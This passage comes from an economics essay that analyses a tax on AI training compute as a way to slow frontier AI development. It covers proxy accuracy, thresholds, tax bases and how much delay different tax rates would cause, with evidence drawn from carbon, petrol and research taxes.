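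The best tax on using the technology equals the expected damage that the company does not bear. In the paper's main example, the initial chance of disaster is 1 percent a year, and half the sectors would be unable to go back, so the expected damage is 0.5 percent of the loss in such a sector. Suppose the public's uncompensated loss there would start at one year's output and grow with the technology at 2.6 percent a year. Discounted at 4 percent, these losses are worth 71 years of output, which makes the tax 36 percent of output. If the technology grows at 3.8 percent, the losses are worth 500 years of output and the tax is 250 percent. A more promising technology should therefore be taxed more and adopted more slowly, because the losses from a permanent disaster grow with the technology. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years with 2.6 percent growth and nearly 60 with 3.8 percent.

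The tax should also change from year to year. It should fall as people become more confident in their understanding of the danger and rise as the technology becomes more capable, so it will fall toward zero only if people learn about the danger faster than the technology improves.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxing every sector at the same rate often can't produce the best result. The tax delays everyone, but the companies with the least to lose still adopt the technology first, even if their sector is the most dangerous to the public. Their example is AI-made disinformation, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A better policy might bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has proved fairly safe, and combining this with a tax works better than either alone. Their case for waiting assumes, as they acknowledge, that society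 learns about the technology at the same speed whether or not anybody uses it. If people learn mainly by building and using AI, they learn less during a delay.

Guerreiro and colleagues also consider what happens when the regulator and the developer disagree about how much harm to expect. Suppose a developer would earn $1 billion by releasing a model. The regulator expects the release to do $2 billion of harm, while the more optimistic developer expects $500 million. A tax on the harm that actually occurs won't stop the release, because the developer expects to pay only $500 million, but a $2 billion tax charged in advance will.

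Even so, Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxes charged in advance generally fall short when a developer can first try a model on a limited number of users. An optimist expects good news from the trial and so wants a larger one than the regulator would choose. To correct for this, the regulator must know how optimistic the developer is. Since optimists would owe more, developers have a reason to feign pessimism. The regulator can only set a rate that suits the average developer, and some trials will be the wrong size. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend direct control instead: the regulator limits the size of the trial and then approves the model or orders its withdrawal. If a release can't be undone, a trial is no help, and the regulator should simply forbid any model whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. (The economist Joshua Gans favours liability after the event over advance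 restrictions in many cases.)

These results are a weaker argument against a training tax than they may seem. The government would base such a tax on its own estimate of the harm, so a developer couldn't lower the tax by being optimistic. In both models, the technology also already exists, and the choice is whether to use or release it. The results are good reasons to control release directly, but they don't show whether anyone should slow the training that comes before it.

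### The first developer and those who follow

A commenter on *Data taxation*, a forum post proposing a tax to slow the development of very capable AI, objected that the harm from a training run, unlike the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, depends on what others have already trained. The first company to train a model of a new generation advances the frontier, and companies that later train similar models add less risk. Charging a billion dollars for a model that others have already surpassed might therefore do nothing for safety.

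Suppose ten companies, one leader and nine followers, each do a training run of the same size. The leader's run adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and each follower's run adds a one-in-100-million chance. The external cost is $80 billion for the leader's run and $800 million for each follower's. A tax on FLOP set to match the average external cost would charge every company about $8.7 billion, so each follower would pay about eleven times the cost of the harm it does, and the leader would pay about a ninth.

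As a remedy, the commenter suggested taxing only models within some distance of the most powerful one in existence. The threshold would then rise with the frontier, and a company repeating last year's work would owe nothing. But if a tax slows only the leaders, their rivals catch up. Felipe Calero makes this point about limits on each company's compute in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, and thinks the result would be worse for some kinds of risk. Several companies at a similar level have more reason to cut corners than one with a comfortable lead.

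Followers may also do more harm, and the leader less, than the objection implies. Each additional company with a dangerous ability is another target for thieves and may itself be careless. If a rival would have trained the same model three months later, the leader has brought the danger forward by only three months, and the tax should reflect only the harm from those extra months. The objection is still a sound criticism of a flat charge per FLOP. It is weaker against a tax with a moving threshold, though such a tax would be harder to write into law.

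### What delay is worth

Delay by itself does little good. If a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone whenever it arrives, delaying the model by a year gives each person, on average, less than four extra days of life. If researchers use the year to cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a person with 40 years left to live gains another 73 days on average.

Delay also leads to deaths that AI could have prevented. Jones's 2023 paper considers an AI that halves the ordinary death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. Saving those lives would make a much larger risk of extinction acceptable. If the value of extra consumption falls at the faster rate, the largest acceptable one-time risk rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent. In a world of 8 billion people, a year without that AI would mean 40 million more deaths, an average loss of 73 days of life per person. A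 year's delay would therefore have to remove about half of a 1 percent extinction risk to break even, before counting any lost growth. Halving the compute in every run would cause a five-month delay, which would have to remove a fifth of that 1 percent risk.

Jones supposes that the death rate would halve, but nobody knows whether the next few frontier models would come close to that. He also doesn't account for age. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old and have fewer than 40 years left, so delay does less harm than this arithmetic implies. Jones adds that many people consider a 10 percent chance of human extinction worse than the certain death of 10 percent of humanity, although each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases.

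Bostrom (2026) argues for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He counts only the interests of people now alive, and in an online preface to the paper he stresses that a full judgement would need other considerations. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, sees a real possibility that he will die in an AI catastrophe before he is 65.

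In many of the cases Bostrom models, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A tax on training would instead slow the earlier phase, which he wants to move through quickly.

### Critical windows and overhang

Calero's argument also depends on when the delay comes. He thinks preparation is most productive in what he calls a critical window, when models are close to a dangerous capability but have not reached it. Safety researchers can then experiment on systems much like the ones they fear, and use them to help with the research. A slowdown should aim to add time for preparation within that window. Extending the window without using it to prepare could make matters worse, because it gives thieves and rivals longer to obtain the models.

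A six-month pause that ends before the window opens does not lengthen the window. Chips and training methods keep improving during the pause, so when it ends, developers can suddenly afford much larger and better runs. Because of this built-up progress, called overhang, they may pass through the window faster than if nobody had paused.

Overhang also makes a long restriction harder to enforce. If chips' performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 percent a year, a run at the legal limit costs a third less after one year and 70 percent less after three. More companies and countries can then afford to break the rule, and they gain more by breaking it. Calero sees an advantage in taxes here because developers willing to pay more can still move ahead, so less overhang builds up. But the tax slows them less as their willingness to pay grows.

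He supports this account with sketched curves and has no data on where any window lies. He also doubts parts of it. A slowdown lasting several years would reduce demand for chips, which might slow improvements in chips, so the overhang might stop growing. He accepts that a complete pause could be right if danger arrives abruptly or without warning.

If Calero is broadly right, a tax at a constant rate is badly timed. Suppose the window covers a fourfold increase in training compute, which takes about ten months at the current pace. A tax that halved the compute used in every run would delay the window by five months but not lengthen it. To make the window last twenty months, the tax would have to halve the pace of growth during the window. The government would need to keep raising the tax rate throughout, and to start before it could be sure that the window had opened.

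## How well training compute measures risk

The second premise is that risk rises with training compute. The tax depends on this because a tax authority can count floating-point operations but can't measure risk itself. Economists have worked out how to measure the efficiency a tax loses when the quantity it taxes doesn't rise with the harm.

### The price of taxing a stand-in

In an earlier example, half of all compute did harm and half did none, and a uniform tax produced only half the gain of a tax on the harmful half alone. The uniform tax was too low for the harmful work and too high for the harmless work. The loss from setting a tax too low or too high grows with the square of the error, just as deadweight loss grows with the square of the tax rate, so one error of $200 million causes as much loss as four errors of $100 million.

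The best tax on a stand-in is therefore the one with the smallest total of squared errors. Finding it is the same problem as fitting a straight line through scattered points, which statisticians call regression. They also calculate R², the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, prove that if one regresses the external cost of each product on the quantity the government taxes, R² is the share of the possible gain that the tax captures.

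The "possible gain" is the improvement from replacing a flat tax, which charges every product the average external cost, with an ideal tax, which charges each product its own external cost. The result holds when the harm from each product doesn't depend on the tax and demand is linear. The errors in the tax must also be unrelated to how strongly buyers respond to prices and to which products they treat as substitutes.

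The table applies the result to five invented kinds of run.

| Kind of run | Compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | External cost | Best tax based on FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading general model | 5 | $500 million | $410 million | −$90 million |
| Rival general model | 4 | $400 million | $330 million | −$70 million |
| Weather-forecasting model | 3 | $0 | $250 million | +$250 million |
| Customer-service chatbot | 2 | $100 million | $170 million | +$70 million |
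| Small model trained on pathogen data | 1 | $250 million | $90 million | −$160 million |

The best-fitting linear tax charges $10 million per run plus $80 million per 10²⁶ FLOP. Its R² is 0.38, so it captures 38 percent of what the government could gain by replacing a flat charge of $250 million with the ideal tax. Compared with no tax, the flat charge achieves 65 percent of the ideal tax's gain and the FLOP tax achieves 78 percent, if all five kinds of run respond equally to price. A low R² therefore means that counting FLOP adds little to a flat charge, but the flat charge may still be worth having.

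Most of the loss comes from the weather model. If the law exempted it and reset the tax on the other four, the share captured would rise from 38 to 84 percent. The pathogen model is harder to address, because a developer won't volunteer that its small model is dangerous.

Jacobsen and colleagues apply their method to American fuel-economy rules. Regulators still used laboratory ratings from a test designed in the 1970s, although a better test existed. The old ratings predicted the new ones with an R² above 0.97, so using the outdated test did almost no harm once regulators corrected for its average bias. But fuel economy predicted a car's lifetime carbon emissions with an R² of only 0.29, because some car models travel many more miles than others before their owners scrap them. Training compute has the same weakness, because it describes an AI model only up to the end of training, and much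 of the harm depends on what happens afterwards.

Nobody can run the regression for AI because there is no record of external costs. Experts could score models for risk, but their scores would contain random errors, and Jacobsen and colleagues show that such errors make R² look lower than it is. If developers respond to the tax by switching from runs it overcharges to runs it undercharges, the tax will do less good than R² suggests.

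### What happened with petrol

The best-known test of a tax on a proxy for harm concerns cars and local air pollution. Drivers of clean and dirty cars pay the same petrol tax per gallon, although a dirty car may do many times more damage. *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2018) finds that even the best uniform petrol tax removes less than a third of the deadweight loss from this pollution.

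In the 2013 working version, Knittel and Sandler used about 120 million records from California's smog checks, in which garages test a car's exhaust and read its odometer. They calculated what each car emitted per mile, valued the damage, and estimated how much drivers cut their mileage when petrol prices rose. They then compared, for 1998 to 2008, a petrol tax with an ideal tax that charged each car for its own pollution.

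| Tax | Share of the original loss that remains |
|---|---|
| Uniform, set at the average damage per gallon | 73% |
| Uniform, set at the best rate | 70% |
| Different in each county | 65% |
| Different for each age of car | 34% |
| Different for each county and age | 27% |

A few very dirty cars cause much of the damage, so a uniform tax based on average damage overcharges more than 72 percent of cars and still undercharges the worst ones. An earlier study, *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*, was more favourable and estimated that a petrol tax would achieve 62 percent of the ideal tax's gain. That study matched 1,261 cars from a household survey with similar cars that regulators had tested. Knittel and Sandler's study is probably the better guide because they had test results for the cars themselves.

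They also derive a formula that applies outside California. If harm per unit follows a lognormal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large, and demand is otherwise the same for everyone, the best uniform tax removes

share of the loss removed = e^(−σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of harm per unit. In California σ² was about 1.47, which means that roughly two-thirds of cars were within a factor of 3.4 of the typical car. The formula then gives 23 percent, not far from the 30 percent in the more detailed simulation. If two-thirds of training runs were within a factor of ten of the typical run in harm per FLOP, a uniform tax would remove only 0.5 percent of the loss.

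A factor of ten is a reasonable guess. In the previous section's example, the leader's run did 100 times as much harm as each of nine follower runs of the same size. With harms in that ratio, the best uniform tax would achieve about 12 percent of the ideal tax's gain. That gain may be so large that 12 percent of it is still worth having, but the gap gives lawmakers a strong reason to look for something better to tax. The share depends on how much harm differs between runs. Doubt about how dangerous AI is in general makes the tax rate hard to set, but it doesn't reduce the share that a well-set tax can achieve.

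California's petrol tax happened to discourage driving most in the dirtiest cars. A 10 percent rise in the petrol price cut driving by 2.9 percent among the quarter of cars that emitted the most nitrogen oxides, and had almost no effect on the cleanest quarter. The best tax rate in 1998 was therefore 86 cents a gallon, above the average damage of 61 cents. A compute tax may have the opposite effect because, as Calero notes, the companies willing to pay most for compute could also be the most dangerous, for example if they are using AI to speed up their own AI research. The tax would then mainly discourage safer work, and the best uniform rate would be below the average harm.

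### From compute to capability

Training a model of a given design with more compute and data makes it predict text more accurately, by an amount developers can forecast fairly well from smaller runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much training compute for each numbered generation of GPT as for the one before. The exception was GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5 but did better on most tests. Compute is thus a good guide to capability when one model has used a hundred times as much as another, but a poor one when the amounts are close. This makes it a more reliable basis for a tax that mainly has to separate frontier models from university projects than for one that has to rank the frontier models.

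Governments have already used training compute as a measure of risk. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (*Beyond Training*, 2026). President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, made developers report the results of safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours such thresholds partly because they burden few companies, each of which does a frontier training run only once or twice a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accepts that compute is an indirect measure of risk but prefers it to tests of the finished model as the main trigger for regulation, because no set of tests can cover every danger.

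*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers training compute a practical measure because methods for counting it exist, developers can estimate the total before they start, and the companies that run the data centres may be able to confirm it. But the report advises against using compute alone and recommends it, if at all, as an easy first filter to pick out developers who deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* likewise calls it a useful pre-screen. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes some experts who would drop compute thresholds entirely and others who would combine them with closer measures of risk.

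Much of this support doesn't apply to a tax. If a filter flags a harmless weather model, an official reviews it and clears it, so the mistake only creates some paperwork. A tax on the same model costs its developer $250 million in the example above, and may stop the project. A filter only needs to catch most of the dangerous models, while a good tax also needs to charge them roughly in proportion to their risk.

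### From capability to danger

Some models take a great deal of compute to train but can't do much harm. The California report notes that models for different kinds of data, such as text, images and video, use vastly different amounts. Epoch AI estimated that Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video generator, took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train, while GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in the same year, took between 1 and 5 × 10²⁵. Sora Turbo may have used more compute than GPT-4o or far less, but in either case the amount of compute is a poor guide to which model would be more useful to a terrorist.

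The type of training also matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining compute as its example of a proxy that can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering have become more important. A tax on all training FLOP would at least cover reinforcement learning, but it would charge the same for 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning as for 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, even if one added much more ability.

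Some training makes a model safer. If a developer uses another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and resist attempts to trick it, a tax of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP would charge the developer $50 million more for a model that does less harm. The government could exempt safety training, but much of the training that makes a model follow instructions also makes it more useful to customers, so developers would have good grounds for claiming a large exemption.

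Two models with identical training can also pose different risks, depending on what their developers do afterward. One developer may keep its model on secure computers and monitor for misuse, while another publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. The California report counts this among the main weaknesses of compute as a measure of risk, since the FLOP total is fixed before the model is released.

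The petrol results suggest taxing compute at different rates for different kinds of model. Charging by the age of the car cut the remaining loss from 70 to 34 percent, although age is only a crude guide to exhaust. For AI, the rate per FLOP might depend on whether a model is general or specialised, whether the developer publishes the weights, or how the model performs on tests for dangerous abilities. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* raises the possibility of thresholds that combine compute with test results. A tax that depended on tests would give developers a reason to make their models look harmless, much as some Californian drivers tampered with their emission controls between smog checks, whereas it is harder to fake whether the weights are published.

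### Which computation to tax

The tax discussed so far applies to the run that produces a model. Calero would rather tax all of a company's R&D compute. He says that final runs account for only about a tenth of that compute, and that most algorithmic progress (methods that get the same result with less compute) comes from the experiments that make up much of the rest. He therefore sees limiting R&D compute as the closest thing he can find to a brake on the speed of AI development. His tax would start above a threshold and rise with a company's total R&D compute. He would also set a fixed cap on that total and a separate cap on individual runs, so that a company couldn't use its whole allowance on one enormous model.

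Calero says in a footnote that the figure of a tenth rests mainly on one estimate for one company in one year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's R&D compute cost $5 billion in 2024. It took $3 billion for training from press reports of documents shown to investors, and added $2 billion for research by assuming that OpenAI had spread that cost over two years. The documents dated from September, so the figures for the last months of the year were projections. The estimate for final runs, about $500 million, depends heavily on GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed OpenAI trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures together give $130 million and the high ones nearly $1.2 billion, so GPT-4.5 alone could have taken 3 to 24 percent of the R&D total.

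Newer figures support the same conclusion. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, they disclosed their spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the models each company had released.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
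| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is high partly because of a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes work on those models. The percentages are also shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. The data cover only three companies, two of which are small.

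A 20 percent tax would have cost OpenAI about $100 million in 2024 if it covered only final training runs, and about $1 billion if it covered all R&D compute. Under the broader tax, a developer couldn't avoid paying by running more experiments to make the final run smaller. But it would also tax experiments in AI safety, including work that never produces a dangerous model, and it would miss ideas that developers pick up from published research. Calero admits that limiting only the largest runs would slow algorithmic progress to some extent, because some methods don't work until somebody tries them at scale.

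R&D compute is also harder to audit, because it includes many smaller jobs whose purpose isn't always clear. Calero would count any computation a company controls if the results help its research, including generating synthetic data and using other companies' models. As a rough check, he suggests subtracting inference compute from the company's total, though a dishonest company could label research as inference.

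Chips are easier to count than training compute, but they are a less direct measure of risk. Epoch AI concludes that frontier labs don't use most of the world's AI compute. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab own about a third of it, and their labs may use less than half of that share. Labs also use many of their chips to serve customers. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If other labs divide their compute in a similar way, less than 30 cents of each dollar raised by a worldwide chip tax would fall on frontier R&D, and perhaps 3 cents on final training runs.

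Electricity is the easiest to measure because utilities already meter it, but a meter doesn't show whether the power went to an AI model or a web page. People may also struggle to classify how power is used, as Faivre and Cen show by asking whether the power behind a search engine should count as AI-related if the search results later become training data.

| Tax base | Fit with risk | Ease of measurement |
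|---|---|---|
| Final runs | Reflects the ability of a particular model, but misses the experiments behind it | Fairly easy, with a few very large jobs a year |
| All R&D compute | Reflects the pace of progress, but includes safety research | Harder, with many jobs and disputed categories |
| Chips | Weak, since most are outside frontier labs | Easy to count, though not by purpose |
| Electricity | Weakest, since it covers all computing and is a small part of training costs | Easiest, since meters already exist |

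For a tax meant to slow development, the choice is between taxing R&D compute and taxing final training runs. R&D compute is the better base if the government can see developers' internal records, because it covers the work that makes the next model possible. If the government can't, a tax on final runs is easier to enforce but leaves about nine-tenths of OpenAI's R&D spending untaxed.

### Thresholds and rising rates

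Any of these taxes would probably have a threshold, and its effect depends on whether the tax applies to the whole run or only to the compute above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and the rate is $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would owe $110 million if the whole run were taxed, and $10 million if only the excess were. The last 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $23 million in chip rental, so with a tax on the whole run they would have to be worth more than $133 million to the developer, and most developers would stop just below the threshold.

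Businesses do try to stay just below regulatory thresholds. British companies must charge value-added tax once their yearly sales pass a set level, and far more of them report sales just below it than just above. In France, where many employment rules begin at 50 workers, companies with 49 are unusually common. Both examples mostly involve small companies, and some of the clustering below the thresholds reflects false reporting, so neither predicts how a frontier developer would respond to a compute threshold. A company planning a training run five times the threshold has little reason to shrink it to a fifth. Smaller developers and companies building specialised models would be nearest the threshold. *Beyond Training* describes several ways to get frontier abilities from a run that stays below it, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones.

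A threshold also exempts small dangerous models. If the first 10²⁶ FLOP are free in the five-run example and the rate on the rest is raised to its best level, $110 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, the share of the gain captured falls from 38 to 30 percent, because the developer of the pathogen model pays no tax. A threshold may still be worthwhile, because a real one would spare thousands of harmless projects that the example leaves out. But the government would need another way to deal with small dangerous models.

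Tax rates that rise with the size of a run make sense if doubling the compute more than doubles the harm. They also reward developers for splitting up their work. Suppose the first 10²⁶ FLOP are free, the next 2 × 10²⁶ cost a dollar per 10¹⁸, and the rest cost two dollars per 10¹⁸. A developer would owe $600 million for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only $300 million for two runs of half the size. To stop developers from training one model in two stages and calling them separate runs, the law would have to count all the compute that went into the model, including any earlier model it was built on. Under a tax on a company's total R&D compute, companies could similarly split their work among subsidiaries, and Calero says the government would need to treat related companies as one.

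The threshold also has to change over time. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A threshold that rises with the frontier, like the one in the previous section, makes sense if the greatest danger comes from whichever model is most capable. But if the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because better methods let developers reach that ability with less compute each year. A government worried about both would need two thresholds, or a second rule that doesn't depend on compute.

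## How much a higher price would slow training

A tax on training compute would delay each new model. Training runs would still grow from year to year, because frontier training compute is growing so fast that even a heavily taxed developer would soon use more than it does now. The length of the delay depends on how strongly developers respond to price and how quickly they would have expanded without the tax.

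### From a tax rate to a delay

The earlier examples assumed that demand is a straight line, which is reasonable for small taxes. But with an elasticity of 1, a straight line implies that a 100 percent tax would end training. For large taxes, a more realistic assumption is that the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price. A tax at rate t multiplies the price by 1 + t, so it multiplies the compute developers buy by (1 + t)^(−ε). Doubling the price then halves purchases if ε is 1 and cuts them by 29 percent if ε is 0.5.

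Suppose training compute would otherwise grow by a factor of g each year. After D years it has multiplied by g^D, and a taxed developer reaches its original target when that growth has cancelled the cut. This happens when g^D = (1 + t)^ε, which gives

delay in years = ε × ln(1 + t) ÷ ln g

With an elasticity of 1 and compute growing fourfold a year, a 100 percent tax delays training by ln 2 ÷ ln 4 years, or six months. The delay does not grow over time, because taxed compute also grows fourfold a year. A model due in January 2028 arrives in July 2028, and one due in January 2030 arrives in July 2030.

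The table shows the delay in months at the current fivefold growth, for which Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

| Tax | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 5.2 | 10.3 |
| 300% | 2.6 | 10.3 | 20.7 |
| 1,000% | 4.5 | 17.9 | 35.8 |

When the elasticity is 1, doubling the price delays developers by exactly one doubling time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives fivefold growth a year, a doubling time of about five months. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through twelve leading models from 2012 to 2026 and gets 3.5-fold growth a year, a doubling time of 6.6 months. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which works from purchases of hardware, has a doubling time of eight to nine months. At this elasticity, a 100 percent tax would therefore cause a delay of five to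 nine months, depending on the estimate.

The delay would be longer if growth slowed for other reasons. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending. If spending stopped rising and compute grew only because chips improved by 49 percent a year, the same tax would cause a delay of 21 months. An intermediate case may be more likely. Epoch AI suggests that the top labs could take a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which they could expand only about as fast as total chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace a 100 percent tax delays training by nine months. (If chips are that scarce, though, their sellers may absorb part of the tax.)

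Better training methods shorten the delay in capability. If they triple the effectiveness of each FLOP every year while compute grows fourfold, capability advances as though compute were growing twelvefold, and the six-month delay shrinks to about three months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that methods improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, that also gives a delay of about three months.

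The three-month estimate assumes that the tax doesn't slow the improvement in methods. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, better methods come from experiments, which need compute. A tax on all R&D compute would halve the experiments as well as the final runs. Methods would then improve more slowly, and the delay would eventually return to the full 5.2 months. If progress also depends on the number of researchers, which the tax doesn't reduce, their figures imply a delay of about four and a half months. A tax on final runs alone wouldn't slow the improvement in methods, so the delay would be only three months.

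The model stops working if AI systems can do enough of the research to improve methods quickly without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI systems can't do this, but the possibility is becoming harder to rule out. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 2 November 2026 that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Eight days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

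### Slowing the growth itself

A constant tax leaves the growth rate alone, so a government that wants slower growth has to keep raising the tax. To hold growth at a factor of h a year instead of g, the tax in year k must satisfy

1 + t = (g ÷ h)^(k/ε)

If the price elasticity of demand for training compute is 1, cutting its growth from fourfold to twofold a year requires a tax of 100 percent in the first year, 300 percent in the second and 700 percent in the third. Over those three years, training compute grows eightfold instead of 64-fold. Training compute now grows fivefold a year, and making its doubling time twice as long requires taxes of 124, 400 and 1,018 percent. If the elasticity is only 0.5, the same slowdown from fivefold growth requires 400, 2,400 and 12,400 percent.

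Calero's critical window is a less extreme case. In the earlier example, the window covers a fourfold increase in compute and lasts ten months. To stretch it to twenty months, the government would have to raise the tax from zero when the window opens to 300 percent when it closes, again assuming an elasticity of 1. That is a large increase for a legislature to approve in under two years, though it could write the schedule into the law in advance.

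As chips get cheaper, a fixed charge per FLOP becomes a larger percentage of the pre-tax price without any new law. The earlier charge of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 44 percent of the cost of Grok 4's run, would cause a delay of 2.7 months. After three years of cheaper chips, the same charge would add 146 percent and cause a delay of 6.7 months. This effect is limited, because once the tax makes up nearly all the price of a FLOP, better chips hardly lower that price, but developers' budgets can still grow.

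Slowing the growth of compute would delay AI progress much more than a one-time reduction would. Whitfill and colleagues measure an AI system's ability by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the system can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a steady rate. They conclude that if R&D compute grew half as fast, time horizons would also grow half as fast.

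To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share training methods but differ in training compute. A single slope relating compute to time horizon accounted for 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared, and for 95 percent after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The slope implies that halving the compute in a final run, with methods unchanged, shortens the tasks a model can manage by about 27 percent. They don't treat this evidence as decisive, because it comes from only two families and most of the time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks.

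OpenAI's own spending forecasts show growth slowing from about 2028. Using those forecasts, the model projects that AI will first succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. An 80 percent success rate is delayed by seven years. More difficult abilities are delayed for longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. A constant tax would instead delay every ability by the same few months.

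### What carbon and petrol taxes have done

All these delays depend on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for frontier training. Carbon prices are the best-studied taxes on a harmful business input. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Ex-Post Evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024) combined 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 carbon-pricing schemes. It found that at least 17 of the schemes had cut emissions by 5–21 percent, compared with estimates of what emissions would have been without them. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking results, lowers the range to 4–15 percent. *Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?* (Green, 2021), a review of 37 studies, was less favorable. It found that reductions were generally no more than 2 percent a year, though taxes did better than schemes that trade emission permits.

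Carbon prices have cut emissions by 4 to 15 percent, which is a respectable result for climate policy. In a country whose emissions would otherwise grow by 1 percent a year, cuts of that size return emissions to their level four to sixteen years earlier. But training compute grows fivefold a year, so the same percentage cuts would delay a training run by between nine days and five weeks. A tax on training compute would have to produce a far larger percentage cut than carbon prices have achieved to cause a noticeable delay.

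A tax on compute might slow training by more than carbon pricing has cut emissions, because the tax rate could be far higher. The percentage cuts in emissions reflect the prices governments set. They aren't elasticities, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of a 100 percent tax on compute.

Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991 at $30 a tonne and raised it to $109 by 2004. In 1990 it had also begun charging 25 percent value-added tax on petrol and diesel. Andersson (2017), in *Cars, Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, compared Sweden with a "synthetic Sweden", a weighted average of other rich countries that had no carbon tax but whose transport emissions had followed a similar path before 1990. From 1990 to 2005, Sweden's transport emissions averaged 10.9 percent below those of the synthetic Sweden. Andersson attributes a reduction of 6.3 percent to the carbon tax alone. A simpler comparison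 with an unweighted average of countries gives 8.1 percent for the two taxes together. A later replication confirmed the direction of the result, according to the referees' reports on it.

Andersson also found that drivers responded about three times as strongly to a change in the carbon tax as to an equal change in the rest of the petrol price. Other studies he cites found ratios of 2.5 to 4 for petrol taxes. The drivers of California's dirtiest cars had an elasticity of 0.29 to the petrol price. If they responded 2.5 to 4 times as strongly to a tax, their elasticity would be between 0.7 and 1.2.

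Several explanations for the difference would not apply to AI developers. Drivers notice tax rises because newspapers report them, but a company that spends billions of dollars on compute notices its price anyway. Some drivers may also cut back more willingly when they know that everyone else has to pay too. Another explanation would apply to developers. Drivers expect taxes to last, while oil prices go up and down, so a tax gives them a better reason to buy a smaller car. Similarly, developers sign multi-year contracts for computing capacity, and a tax they expected to last would affect those contracts more than a temporary rise in rental prices.

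In another respect the Swedish evidence is too favourable. Andersson's result comes from transport, which paid the full carbon tax, and drivers could not easily avoid it by commuting abroad. Sweden cut the carbon tax on factories to a quarter of the general rate in 1993 because it feared they would lose business to foreign competitors.

### What research taxes have done

Taxes on research are a better comparison, because companies that do research, like AI developers, spend now in the hope of profits later. Most of the evidence comes from tax credits, which make research cheaper. In a 2000 survey, the economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen concluded that a dollar of credit leads to about a dollar of extra research, roughly an elasticity of 1. But companies can claim a credit by relabelling ordinary spending as research, so the true response may be weaker than the recorded one.

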